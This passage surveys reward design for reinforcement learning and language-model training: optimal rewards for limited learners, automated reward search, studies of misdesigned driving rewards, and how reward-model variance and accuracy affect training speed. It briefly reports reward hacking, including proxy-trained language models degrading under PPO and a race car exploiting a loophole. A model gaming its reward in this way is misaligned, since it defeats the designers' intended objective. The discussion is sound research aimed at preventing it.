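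Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger effect with a different limitation. Their agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. After it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, but the agent couldn't see a worm until it reached it. It also planned as if its current observation told it everything relevant, so it couldn't take account of which corridors it had already checked. The candidate rewards had the form

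r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action it took on the previous step scores 0 on the last term, and one it took ten steps ago scores 0.9.

Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, an agent that moved at random ate 60.5, and the agent with the best reward ate 408.7. The best reward gave 0.147 (β₁) for eating and, with β₂ = 0.989, about 0.89 for repeating an action after ten steps, which is six times as much. The food-only agent did worse than chance because its faulty model predicted worms wherever it had found them before, so it got stuck. Potential-based shaping couldn't have helped, because it doesn't change which plan is best under the faulty model.

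Sorg and colleagues ran the same task for longer and added others. The scores below are worms eaten per step, averaged over 200 trials of 200,000 steps:

| Task | Agent's limitation | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Reference agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden worm | Can't take account of where it has searched | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | Can't tell two dark locations apart | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
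| Windy grid | Ignores how the wind depends on the worm's location | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The reference agent in the hidden-worm task keeps track of where the worm might be. In the other two tasks, it takes the best route that avoids the troublesome area. When rewarded only for eating, the dark-room agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward penalized it for being where its model made large errors, so it went around the room instead of through it. This reward also worked in another layout, the windy grid, where it scored 0.0782, close to the 0.0806 of the reward chosen for that grid.

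Sorg and colleagues also tested their conjecture about unbounded agents, using a version of the corridors in which the agent could always see the worm. They varied how far ahead it planned, from zero to nine steps. With zero steps, it acted at random under any reward. With eight or more, it could foresee eating the worm from anywhere, and the designer's reward was optimal. At the depths in between, a different reward improved performance, in some cases by at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

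These results show that the best training reward for a limited learner can differ greatly from the designer's objective. They are weaker evidence about how easily a designer would find that reward. The environments were tiny, and the researchers knew each agent's limitation and chose reward terms that might compensate for it. They also simulated whole lifetimes for every candidate reward, which would take far too much computation for a large model.

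### Automating the search

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that improves the reward during a single lifetime. The agent plans a few steps ahead using a reward with adjustable parameters θ, and more often picks the actions that score higher. A small change in θ changes these scores, and so the agent's choices, and so the designer's average score U. By the chain rule,

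∂U/∂θ = ∂U/∂(policy) × ∂(policy)/∂θ

Ordinary policy gradient methods estimate the first factor from experience. The second is the effect of the reward parameters on the outcome of planning, which the agent can calculate while it plans. In practice, the agent keeps a fading record z of how θ influenced its recent choices, and after each step it makes the update

θ ← θ + α × (designer's reward) × z

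where α sets the size of the change. When the agent eats a worm, θ shifts in the direction that makes its recent actions more likely.

Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the parameters converge, typically to a local optimum. In the visible-worm corridors, agents that started with a reward for eating improved at every planning depth below six. At depth six they could not improve, because the worm was never more than six steps away.

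The form of the reward also affected how fast and how well agents learned. With a separate parameter for every observation and action, agents at every planning depth approached the best possible score. A compact reward based on how recently the agent had visited each place led to faster learning at depths three to five, but agents that planned less far ahead stayed below the optimum. The more flexible reward could also compensate for a map that lacked the internal walls, though learning then took over ten times as long.

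Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, built a method called BARFI that learns how far to trust a designer's hints. It combines them with the task reward:

r = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × r_task + φ₃(s) × r_hint

An inner loop trains a policy on r. An outer loop adjusts the three φ functions so that the resulting policy scores higher on the task reward alone. φ₃ in effect sets how much weight the hints get in each state, and it can fall to zero or become negative. The outer loop also favors a low discount factor for the inner learner. A reward that works for a short-sighted learner must give useful feedback soon after each action, which tends to make learning faster.

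Retraining the policy from scratch after every change to φ would be very slow. BARFI instead relies on the inner learner's gradient being zero at convergence. Differentiating that condition gives an estimate of how the final policy would shift if φ changed slightly, and the outer loop uses that estimate to update φ.

The researchers tested BARFI on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart for a maximum score of 500. When the hints favored a bad policy, simply adding them to the task reward scored 9.04, while BARFI scored 475.5. When the hints were good, simple addition scored 498.9 and BARFI 487.2, so protecting against bad hints lowered the score only slightly. In a grid with a misleading bonus of 50 at the center and a reward of 100 at the goal, BARFI learned to penalize entering the center.

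In the same comparison, potential-based shaping scored 8.98 with good hints and 500 with bad ones. These scores are little evidence for or against the shaping theorem, because the researchers used hints about actions as potentials without the correction that such potentials need.

Both methods get their feedback from the designer's objective. If the learner never earns any task reward, neither method has feedback to show which changes help. And if the task reward is wrong, both will find the training reward that best produces the wrong result.

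### Rewards that suit only one learner

Most people search for a good reward by hand. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This is an informal version of the optimal reward problem. The main objection to it is that the chosen reward may suit only the learner used in the search.

To test this, Booth and colleagues returned to the hungry-thirsty task, with episodes of 200 steps. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents were free of hunger. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm, ranked the rewards again, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11,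 so a reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under the other.

They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that experts had written. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, DDQN totaled 232,055 hunger-free steps, while A2C totaled only 107. Thirty further runs narrowed the gap to roughly 139,000 against 15,000.

The optimal reward problem already implies some of this, since it defines the best reward for a given learner. The dependence causes harm when someone reuses the reward with a new algorithm, or compares two algorithms using a reward tuned for one of them. The results also somewhat support the designer's own objective. Among the 107 rewards, the plain reward for not being hungry was the best for both A2C and PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. The 2009 experiment had found that this kind of reward worked very poorly for Q-learning.

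### Rewards that rank the wrong outcome higher

Trial and error can also produce a reward whose optimal policy is wrong. In a second study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could on the hungry-thirsty task. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They tried an average of 4.1 rewards each, and 97% added other terms to the plain reward, even though it would have worked with any of the available algorithms.

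For 53% of participants, the final reward had the wrong optimal policy in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The optimal policy for this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks sensible. The agent can stay at the water and collect 0.3 on most steps, while a trip to the food risks a walk back at −1 per step.

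This mistake was typical. In their comments, 83% of participants described setting rewards by how good each condition was, and only 30% noted how rewards add up over time.

Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts. The researchers classed 15 of them (68%) as having overfitted their reward, because an earlier reward by the same person did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The test didn't account for which algorithm each participant had chosen, so it shows that the final rewards weren't robust, but they may still have suited the participants' own agents.

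Published research has similar problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail. Failing any of the first four checks shows a problem with the reward, and failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

| What to check for | Finding or example |
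| --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping, meaning rewards for how to act and not for results | 13 of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 studied in detail discussed whether it was safe |
| A ranking of outcomes that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes a learner can find | One car kept to the center of a race track when a faster line was available |
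| Missing considerations | A reward might ignore passengers' comfort |
| The same consideration counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs would overlap |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 teams that described their process had used it |
| An incomplete description of the task | Only 1 of 10 papers described its reward, discount factor, time steps and stopping rules in full |

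A reward from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how a crash can come out ahead. The car earned 1 point for each meter of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It lost 2 points for moving fully into the other lane, 2 for moving fully onto the sidewalk, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues compared three versions of a one-kilometer trip, in which the car reaches 60 km/h:

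- Staying parked earns 0.
- Driving 500 meters and then crashing in the other lane earns 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501.
- Completing the trip earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.

The reward therefore ranks a certain crash far above not driving at all. A heavier crash penalty could correct this ranking and still tolerate far too much risk. To make a car that crashes on one trip in 100,000 no better than a parked one, the trip with the crash would have to score about −100 million. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

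Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained car crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. This puts the reward's two jobs, training the car and judging it, in conflict. Knox and colleagues suggest judging the car by a true reward fixed at a realistic level of risk, and training it on a separate version whose crash penalty starts small and rises to its true value as the car improves.

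### Keeping the designer's objective separate

Booth and colleagues likewise recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one as an adjustable setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then tune the training reward freely, as long as the other stays fixed and is the only one used to judge the agent. This makes trial and error less dangerous, because an agent trained on a bad reward will score poorly on the fixed one. Knox and colleagues would revise the fixed reward after watching an agent only if its behavior had changed the designer's understanding of what counts as success.

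A designer can also choose a reward by its average performance across many learners. This only requires replacing the single learner A in the definition with a range of algorithms and settings. The resulting reward may be slightly worse for each learner than one tuned to that learner, but it is more likely to still work well if the algorithm changes. A designer who will only use one learner might do better to tune the reward and the algorithm's settings together.

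Neither remedy helps when the designer can't write down the fixed reward. People may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, studied a measure of how well a reward agrees with such rankings. It is a form of Kendall's tau:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A TAC of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement. For the three CARLA trips, the reward ranks completing the trip above both alternatives, as people do, but reverses their order for parking and crashing. Its TAC is (2 − 1)/√(3 × 3), or about 0.33.

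The designer can calculate this without training an agent, so the result doesn't depend on a particular learner. Muslimani and colleagues tested whether it helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. They all saw an expert's preferences between pairs of landings and the returns their own weights gave each landing, and six of them also saw the TAC. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the target pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The people who saw the TAC also reported a 30% lower workload.

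The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain with groups of only six and five. TAC covers only the pairs that someone has ranked, and it counts every disagreement equally. A reward that ranks 99 of 100 pairs correctly has a TAC of 0.98, even if its one mistake is to rank a fatal crash above a safe stop. A reward with a high TAC may also be hard to learn from.

Participants still adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximize a smooth version of TAC. The usual training method for reward models makes large corrections for every pair the model gets badly wrong, even if the person's label was a mistake, while the smooth version makes only small corrections for such pairs.

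In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, this method was used to set how much weight a reward gives to progress along the track, based on pairs of laps ranked by time. It chose a weight of 7.0, while the usual method chose 0.5. Drivers trained with the weight of 7.0 averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for the weight of 0.5 and 276.0 for the simulator's default reward, which had a weight of 1. Elsewhere, the learned rewards worked much less well than the true reward. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on the learned rewards scored about 1,011, while agents trained on the true reward scored 2,540.

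Language models can also take over the trial and error. In Eureka, a system from 2024, a language model writes reward functions as code, agents train on them, and the language model revises the code based on the results. Muslimani and colleagues left such tools out of their 2026 user study because the training runs take too long for an interactive session. A check like TAC could reject some candidates before any training if people had already ranked suitable examples. Writing the code automatically doesn't remove the risk of overfitting, however. If every candidate is tested with the same algorithm, the winner may depend on that algorithm as much as a hand-tuned reward does.

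## Why a more accurate reward can train a language model more slowly

Solving the optimal reward problem by trial takes too much computation for a large language model, so developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers the same way people do. A more accurate reward model is closer to the intended objective, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a language model more slowly than one that gets most pairs wrong.

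### Ranking outputs and separating them

Ranking accuracy is the share of output pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the ground truth reward. It takes no account of how far apart the scores are. Reward variance does, and it also depends on how likely the policy is to produce each output:

variance = Σ π(y) × (r(y) − V)²

Here π(y) is the probability of output y, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's average reward. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled outputs.

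Suppose a policy can give three outputs, A, B and C, and two reward models score them as follows:

| | A | B | C | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | |
| True reward | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.094 |
| Correctly ranking model | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Wrong model | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.248 |

The first model ranks all three pairs correctly but barely separates A from B. The second model wrongly ranks B above C but separates A and B widely. The policy almost always produces A or B, so two sampled outputs include C only about 2% of the time.

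Suppose also that the policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each output, and that training follows the exact gradient. At the start, training on the wrong model raises the average true reward almost 90 times as fast as training on the correct one. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on the wrong model takes about 70 steps to bring the probability of B to 90%, for a true reward of about 0.54. Training on the correct model takes about 700 steps to bring the probability of C to 50%. After that, the true reward keeps rising toward 1, while training on the wrong model keeps the policy at B, with a true reward of about 0.6. A developer who stopped after 200 steps would therefore get a better policy from the wrong model, but after 2,000 steps the correct model would give the better policy.

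Learning speed doesn't matter if the reward model only selects among finished outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the correct model returns C whenever C appears and averages a true reward of 0.66, while the wrong model almost always returns B and averages 0.60. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, even though training with it can be very slow.

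How well a reward model selects responses is also a poor guide to how well it trains a language model, because training can lead to reward hacking. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three kinds of reward model that performed similarly in best-of-N selection. When the researchers used them to train a one-billion-parameter language model with PPO, two of the three quickly degraded because of reward hacking.

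### Why low variance flattens the objective

In the three-output example, the gradient changes each output's logit in proportion to π(y) × (r(y) − V). The squared length of the gradient is therefore

Σ π(y)² × (r(y) − V)²

Since no probability exceeds 1, π(y)² is never larger than π(y), so this sum is never larger than the variance. The gradient therefore can't be longer than the square root of the variance. It starts at about 0.013 under the correct model and 0.35 under the wrong one. Researchers call an objective with such small gradients flat, because small changes to the policy hardly alter its average reward.

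A small gradient at the start might still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well. They derive a minimum for the training time t needed to raise an average reward by a chosen amount:

t ≥ C × (average variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is the training reward's variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The gain can be in any reward, including the true one. C depends on the size of the gain, the maximum output length, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and how strongly the network's parameters affect its predictions. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000 and C stays the same, the minimum rises tenfold. For a policy with a separate logit for each output, the exponent is −1/2, so the same drop in variance raises the minimum about 32-fold.

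This is a minimum, and training can take much longer. In the example, the −1/2 version implies that the correct model needs at least 19 steps to raise the true reward by 0.2, but it actually needs nearly 700.

The theorem about accuracy builds on this bound. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly. It gives the likely outputs nearly equal scores while still ranking them correctly. A very inaccurate reward model can train the same policy quickly if it scores one good output far above everything else and the policy already produces that output fairly often. This model can rank all the remaining outputs backward, so with 1,000 possible outputs, it would order at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

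These are extreme cases, but a more general version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels. At nearly every level, some reward models train a language model quickly and others slowly. The theorem therefore implies that accuracy alone doesn't determine training speed, not that accurate reward models are slow.

The proofs simplify real training. Both results assume exact gradients, but a language model's trainer can only estimate gradients from samples. The lower bound on training time applies to models that write text token by token, but the theorem about accuracy applies only to policies with a separate logit for each output. In a real network, making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of similar answers, so experiments are needed to show whether the effect matters in practice.

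### The Pythia experiments

Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with ranked answers. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth reward in place of human judgment. They also relabeled all the preference data with ArmoRM, so the preferences were consistent and had no labeling noise.

The researchers then trained five reward models on different data mixtures, ranging from only answer pairs generated by Pythia to only pairs from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward by dividing the ground truth reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but removed most of the separation between scores on those prompts. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training.

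| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% Pythia pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% Pythia pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% Pythia pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% Pythia pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

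The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in ground truth reward after one epoch of training. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on Pythia's answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models. The researchers built one of them to be both accurate and slow, which helps explain the negative correlations with accuracy.

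In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the ground truth reward more than training on the ground truth itself. With longer training, the ground truth reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and could decline, as happens in reward hacking. Accurate reward models also tended to change the policy less for the same gain. The experiment lasted six epochs, which covered the prompts three times, so it mostly measured the early period in which a fast proxy has the advantage.

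Each reward was scaled to have a total variance of 1 across all prompts and answers, so the ground truth's variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of its variation was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which a policy can't choose, so it can't learn from that part.

AI judges can have the same weakness. According to *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores can agree well with a reference overall but distinguish poorly between answers to the same prompt. The paper suggests that such a judge would also slow training, though its experiments tested only the selection of finished answers.

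Three further experiments with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, show which part of the result is most reliable:

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in ground truth | Variance with accuracy, and gain in ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
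| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Variance predicted fairly well how fast the training reward rose, but in the smaller model it predicted the ground truth reward much less well. This is expected, because variance measures how strongly a reward pushes the policy, and accuracy is needed to push it in the right direction. In the last experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance couldn't explain much of the difference between them.

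### Errors that help

Low variance at the start of training isn't the only cause of slow progress. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, asks which outputs gain probability during training. It sorts reward errors by their effect on the ground truth reward:

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
| --- | --- |
| A bad output gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
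| A bad output that is likelier than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful, because the policy can stall there |
| An output gets the wrong reward, but one below the policy's average | Benign, unless the output is among the best |
| A very unlikely output gets the wrong reward | Benign |
| A mediocre output that is likelier than the best one gets a low reward | Beneficial, because the policy avoids stalling there |

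The beneficial case follows from the rule for logits. The change in a logit depends on the output's probability as well as its reward, so the logit of a common, mediocre output can rise faster than that of a rare, excellent one. The researchers demonstrated this with five outputs, where the best had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and the other three had −1. In one version, the policy started with a probability of 0.05 for the best output, 0.5 for the mediocre one and 0.15 for each of the others.

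The average reward is then 0. The best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre output's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. The policy soon produced the mediocre output almost every time and kept doing so for a long time. When the researchers lowered the mediocre output's reward to −1, the average fell to −0.9, only the best output scored above it, and the policy moved straight to the best output. This false reward saved more time when the best output was rarer at the start.

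Choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would have been a mistake here, because the variance is 0.82 under the true rewards and only 0.19 under the false ones. Learning under the true rewards slows later, once the policy has concentrated on the mediocre output. When that output has a probability of 99% and the best one has 1%, the variance is about 0.0004, and learning almost stops.

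The researchers prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If p is the best output's initial probability, the time needed grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) under the true rewards and no faster than 1/p under the corrected rewards, so the difference grows without limit as p shrinks. But the ratio that the proof guarantees grows very slowly because the exponents are so close. For it to increase tenfold, p would have to shrink by a factor of ten trillion.

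The proof also assumes that learning one output has no direct effect on another. But if a program that passes nine tests out of ten is one small correction away from a perfect program, making the first more likely may also make the second more likely. The paper shows that when the two outputs are similar enough, a low reward for the mediocre one can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one. If learning one makes the other less likely, the stall gets worse.

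The paper's guarantee that errors on unlikely outputs are benign also weakens with longer training, because its bound requires the initial probability of those outputs to be exponentially smaller the longer training runs. Suppose the errors are at most 1 in size and the resulting policy must stay within 0.01 of the one trained on correct rewards. After the equivalent of ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the bound guarantees this only if the affected outputs started with a total probability below about one in a million. The result therefore gives little reassurance about long training, in which a policy may discover an exploit it almost never produced at first.

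### Choosing a reward model before training

If some errors are harmless, a measure of accuracy shouldn't penalize them, so *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as correct if the preferred answer scores higher than every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward for that prompt. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2, the rejected one scores 0.3, and the average is 0.5. The ranking is wrong, but training will usually make both answers less likely, so harm-aware accuracy still counts the example as correct.

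The researchers trained four language models of one to three billion parameters with each of 13 public reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to likely answers didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark for reward models, predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

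Part of the difficulty is that the best reward model depends on the language model. The table shows the gain in ground truth reward from two of the 13:

| Language model | Trained with InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | Trained with GRM-Llama3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 (best of 13) | 0.218 (11th) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.220 (worst) | 0.374 (best) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 (worst) | 0.457 (best) |
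| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 (worst) | 2.257 (best) |

The InternLM2 reward model was the best choice for OLMo but made the smaller Llama model much worse. After training with it, the Llama model's answers beat its original ones in only 0.9% of comparisons judged by a GPT model. Neither accuracy measure predicted this difference, because ordinary accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% for both language models and harm-aware accuracy was about 85% for both.

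Razin and colleagues had predicted this kind of dependence. Suppose there are two excellent answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first, while another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that already produces the first answer fairly often will learn quickly from the first reward model, but it may learn almost nothing from the second because it hardly ever produces the answer that model scores highly. In their own test of four public reward models, the one that yielded the highest ground truth reward also varied between language models.

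That test also showed that high variance alone doesn't make a good reward model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest rise in training reward, but it was inaccurate, so the ground truth reward didn't rise to match. Multiplying all the scores doesn't fix low variance either. Multiplying by ten raises the variance a hundredfold, but it amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal, and in preliminary experiments this kind of scaling didn't change the trends. The researchers suggest training reward models to leave a wider margin between good and bad answers, but they consider the best method an open question.

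A developer has good reason to measure both accuracy and variance on answers from the model about to be trained. Estimating them takes little compute compared with a full training run. If two reward models are about equally accurate, the one with higher variance is likely to train the model faster. A short trial run can catch failures that neither measure predicts, such as the one with the smaller Llama model.

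The results give much weaker support for choosing a less accurate reward model because it trains faster. The proxies' advantage appeared early in short runs with small language models, and most tests used another reward model in place of human judges. Longer training gives the policy more time to find the proxy's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model has to stay reliable on the outputs that optimization leads the policy to produce, and accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't guarantee this. The results give even less support for the claim that the intended objective is the wrong target. In the three-output example, the faster reward never gets the policy to the best output.

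### When partial credit is harder to learn from

Training can also stall when a program can check the answers. Partial credit gives a middling reward to outputs that fail the task, and early in training these may be far more common than full successes, so this reward may be harder to optimize than it looks.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each prompt ended with two constraints on the answer, such as starting with a verb. One version of the training gave a reward of 0.5 for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. The model made 96 attempts at each prompt and trained for 1,000 steps.

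When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. When it initially met them about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed similar patterns.

Suppose a model meets the easy constraint 60% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. With partial credit of 0.5 per constraint, its average reward is 0.31. Answers that meet only the easy constraint make up 58.8% of attempts and score 0.19 above average, while answers that meet both make up 1.2% and score 0.69 above average. Multiplying frequency by advantage gives 0.112 for the first group and 0.008 for the second, so the partial successes get about 13 times as much total reinforcement as the full successes.

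Once every attempt meets the easy constraint, the two rewards are equivalent. Partial credit gives 0.5 or 1 and the binary reward gives 0 or 1, but subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation produces the same advantages from both. So any lasting harm from partial credit must come earlier, while the model is learning the easy constraint. If the model stops meeting the hard constraint during that time, neither reward can help it learn that constraint afterward.

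Training with the binary reward still depends on the model producing some full successes by chance. In the setting where this reward outperformed partial credit, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. A developer who can do only one run might reasonably prefer partial credit, to be sure the model learns the easy constraint.

A large difference in starting probabilities doesn't always cause a stall, either. With some other pairs of constraints, the model learned both quickly under partial credit, including cases where the binary reward failed because the model almost never satisfied both at the start. The researchers chose the reported pairs as examples of typical behavior, so the experiment shows that each outcome can happen, but not how often.

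Before choosing between a binary reward and partial credit, a developer can sample the starting model and count its full and partial successes. If full successes are rare and partial ones are common, the binary reward is worth trying. If full successes almost never occur, partial credit may be the only reward that gets training started. Sun and colleagues found that in this situation, starting with partial credit and then switching to the binary reward worked better than using the binary reward throughout. Alternatively, a developer can use the binary reward from the start, with a curriculum.

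## Making the tasks easier and leaving the objective alone

A curriculum avoids the choice between a binary reward and partial credit by changing the problems. The model starts on problems it can sometimes solve, and it never earns reward for a program that only partly works.

*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) used a series of six environments of rising difficulty to train agents. Training on only the hardest environment failed, as did training on only the two hardest. Every agent that started with easier environments than these reached a 100% success rate on the hardest. Agents that trained on more intermediate environments also adapted faster after each change.

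The traditional obstacle is that someone has to rank the tasks by difficulty. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a theoretical result by Weinshall and colleagues that curricula speed up learning most at the beginning of training, but adds that few datasets come ordered from easy to hard. Ranking is easier when a language model trains on checkable problems, because a developer can let the model attempt each problem several times and count the successes. The ranking then reflects how hard each problem is for that model, and the developer can update it during training.

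### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward on that problem has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Low reward variance means a small gradient, so the model learns little from problems it almost always or almost never solves.

A group of attempts at such a problem is also likelier to tie and so teach nothing. With eight attempts, the chance that all of them agree is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

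| Success rate p | Reward variance | Chance that all eight attempts agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% |

The figures are the same for success rates of 0.95 and 0.99, so a problem the model has nearly mastered wastes as much computation as one it can barely solve.

Such problems are common. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 math problems from the DAPO-17k dataset and had two models attempt each one 50 times. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed every attempt on about 34% of the problems, and the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 25.8%.

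Even when the outcomes differ, the gradient estimate can be too noisy to use. Zhang and colleagues compare the squared length of the true gradient with the variance of its estimate, a ratio known as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). For N attempts at a problem with a success rate below 1/4 or above 3/4, they prove that

SNR < 4N × p(1 − p)

With 24 attempts and a success rate of p = 0.01, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is below 0.95. The paper's lower bound on the expected improvement from one training step is proportional to 1 − 1/SNR, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement when the SNR is below 1. The SNR bound doesn't apply to success rates between 1/4 and 3/4, so it gives a reason to avoid very low and very high success rates but doesn't prove that 50% is the best target.

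### How current methods pick tasks

A simple approach, which the training method DAPO uses, is to generate a full set of attempts for every problem and then discard the problems on which all attempts agree. This fills each batch with useful problems but wastes the attempts at the others. Zhang and colleagues' method, SPEED, screens the problems first:

1. The model attempts each candidate problem a few times, typically four to eight.
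2. SPEED drops the problem for now if all of these attempts succeed or all fail.
3. The model makes the remaining attempts at each surviving problem, for a total of 24 in the experiments.
4. Training uses all 24 attempts, and the next round of screening uses the updated model.

With four screening attempts, a problem with a success rate of 0.5 passes screening 88% of the time, one with a rate of 0.05 passes 19% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01 passes 4% of the time. Hard problems therefore use little compute until the model begins to solve them.

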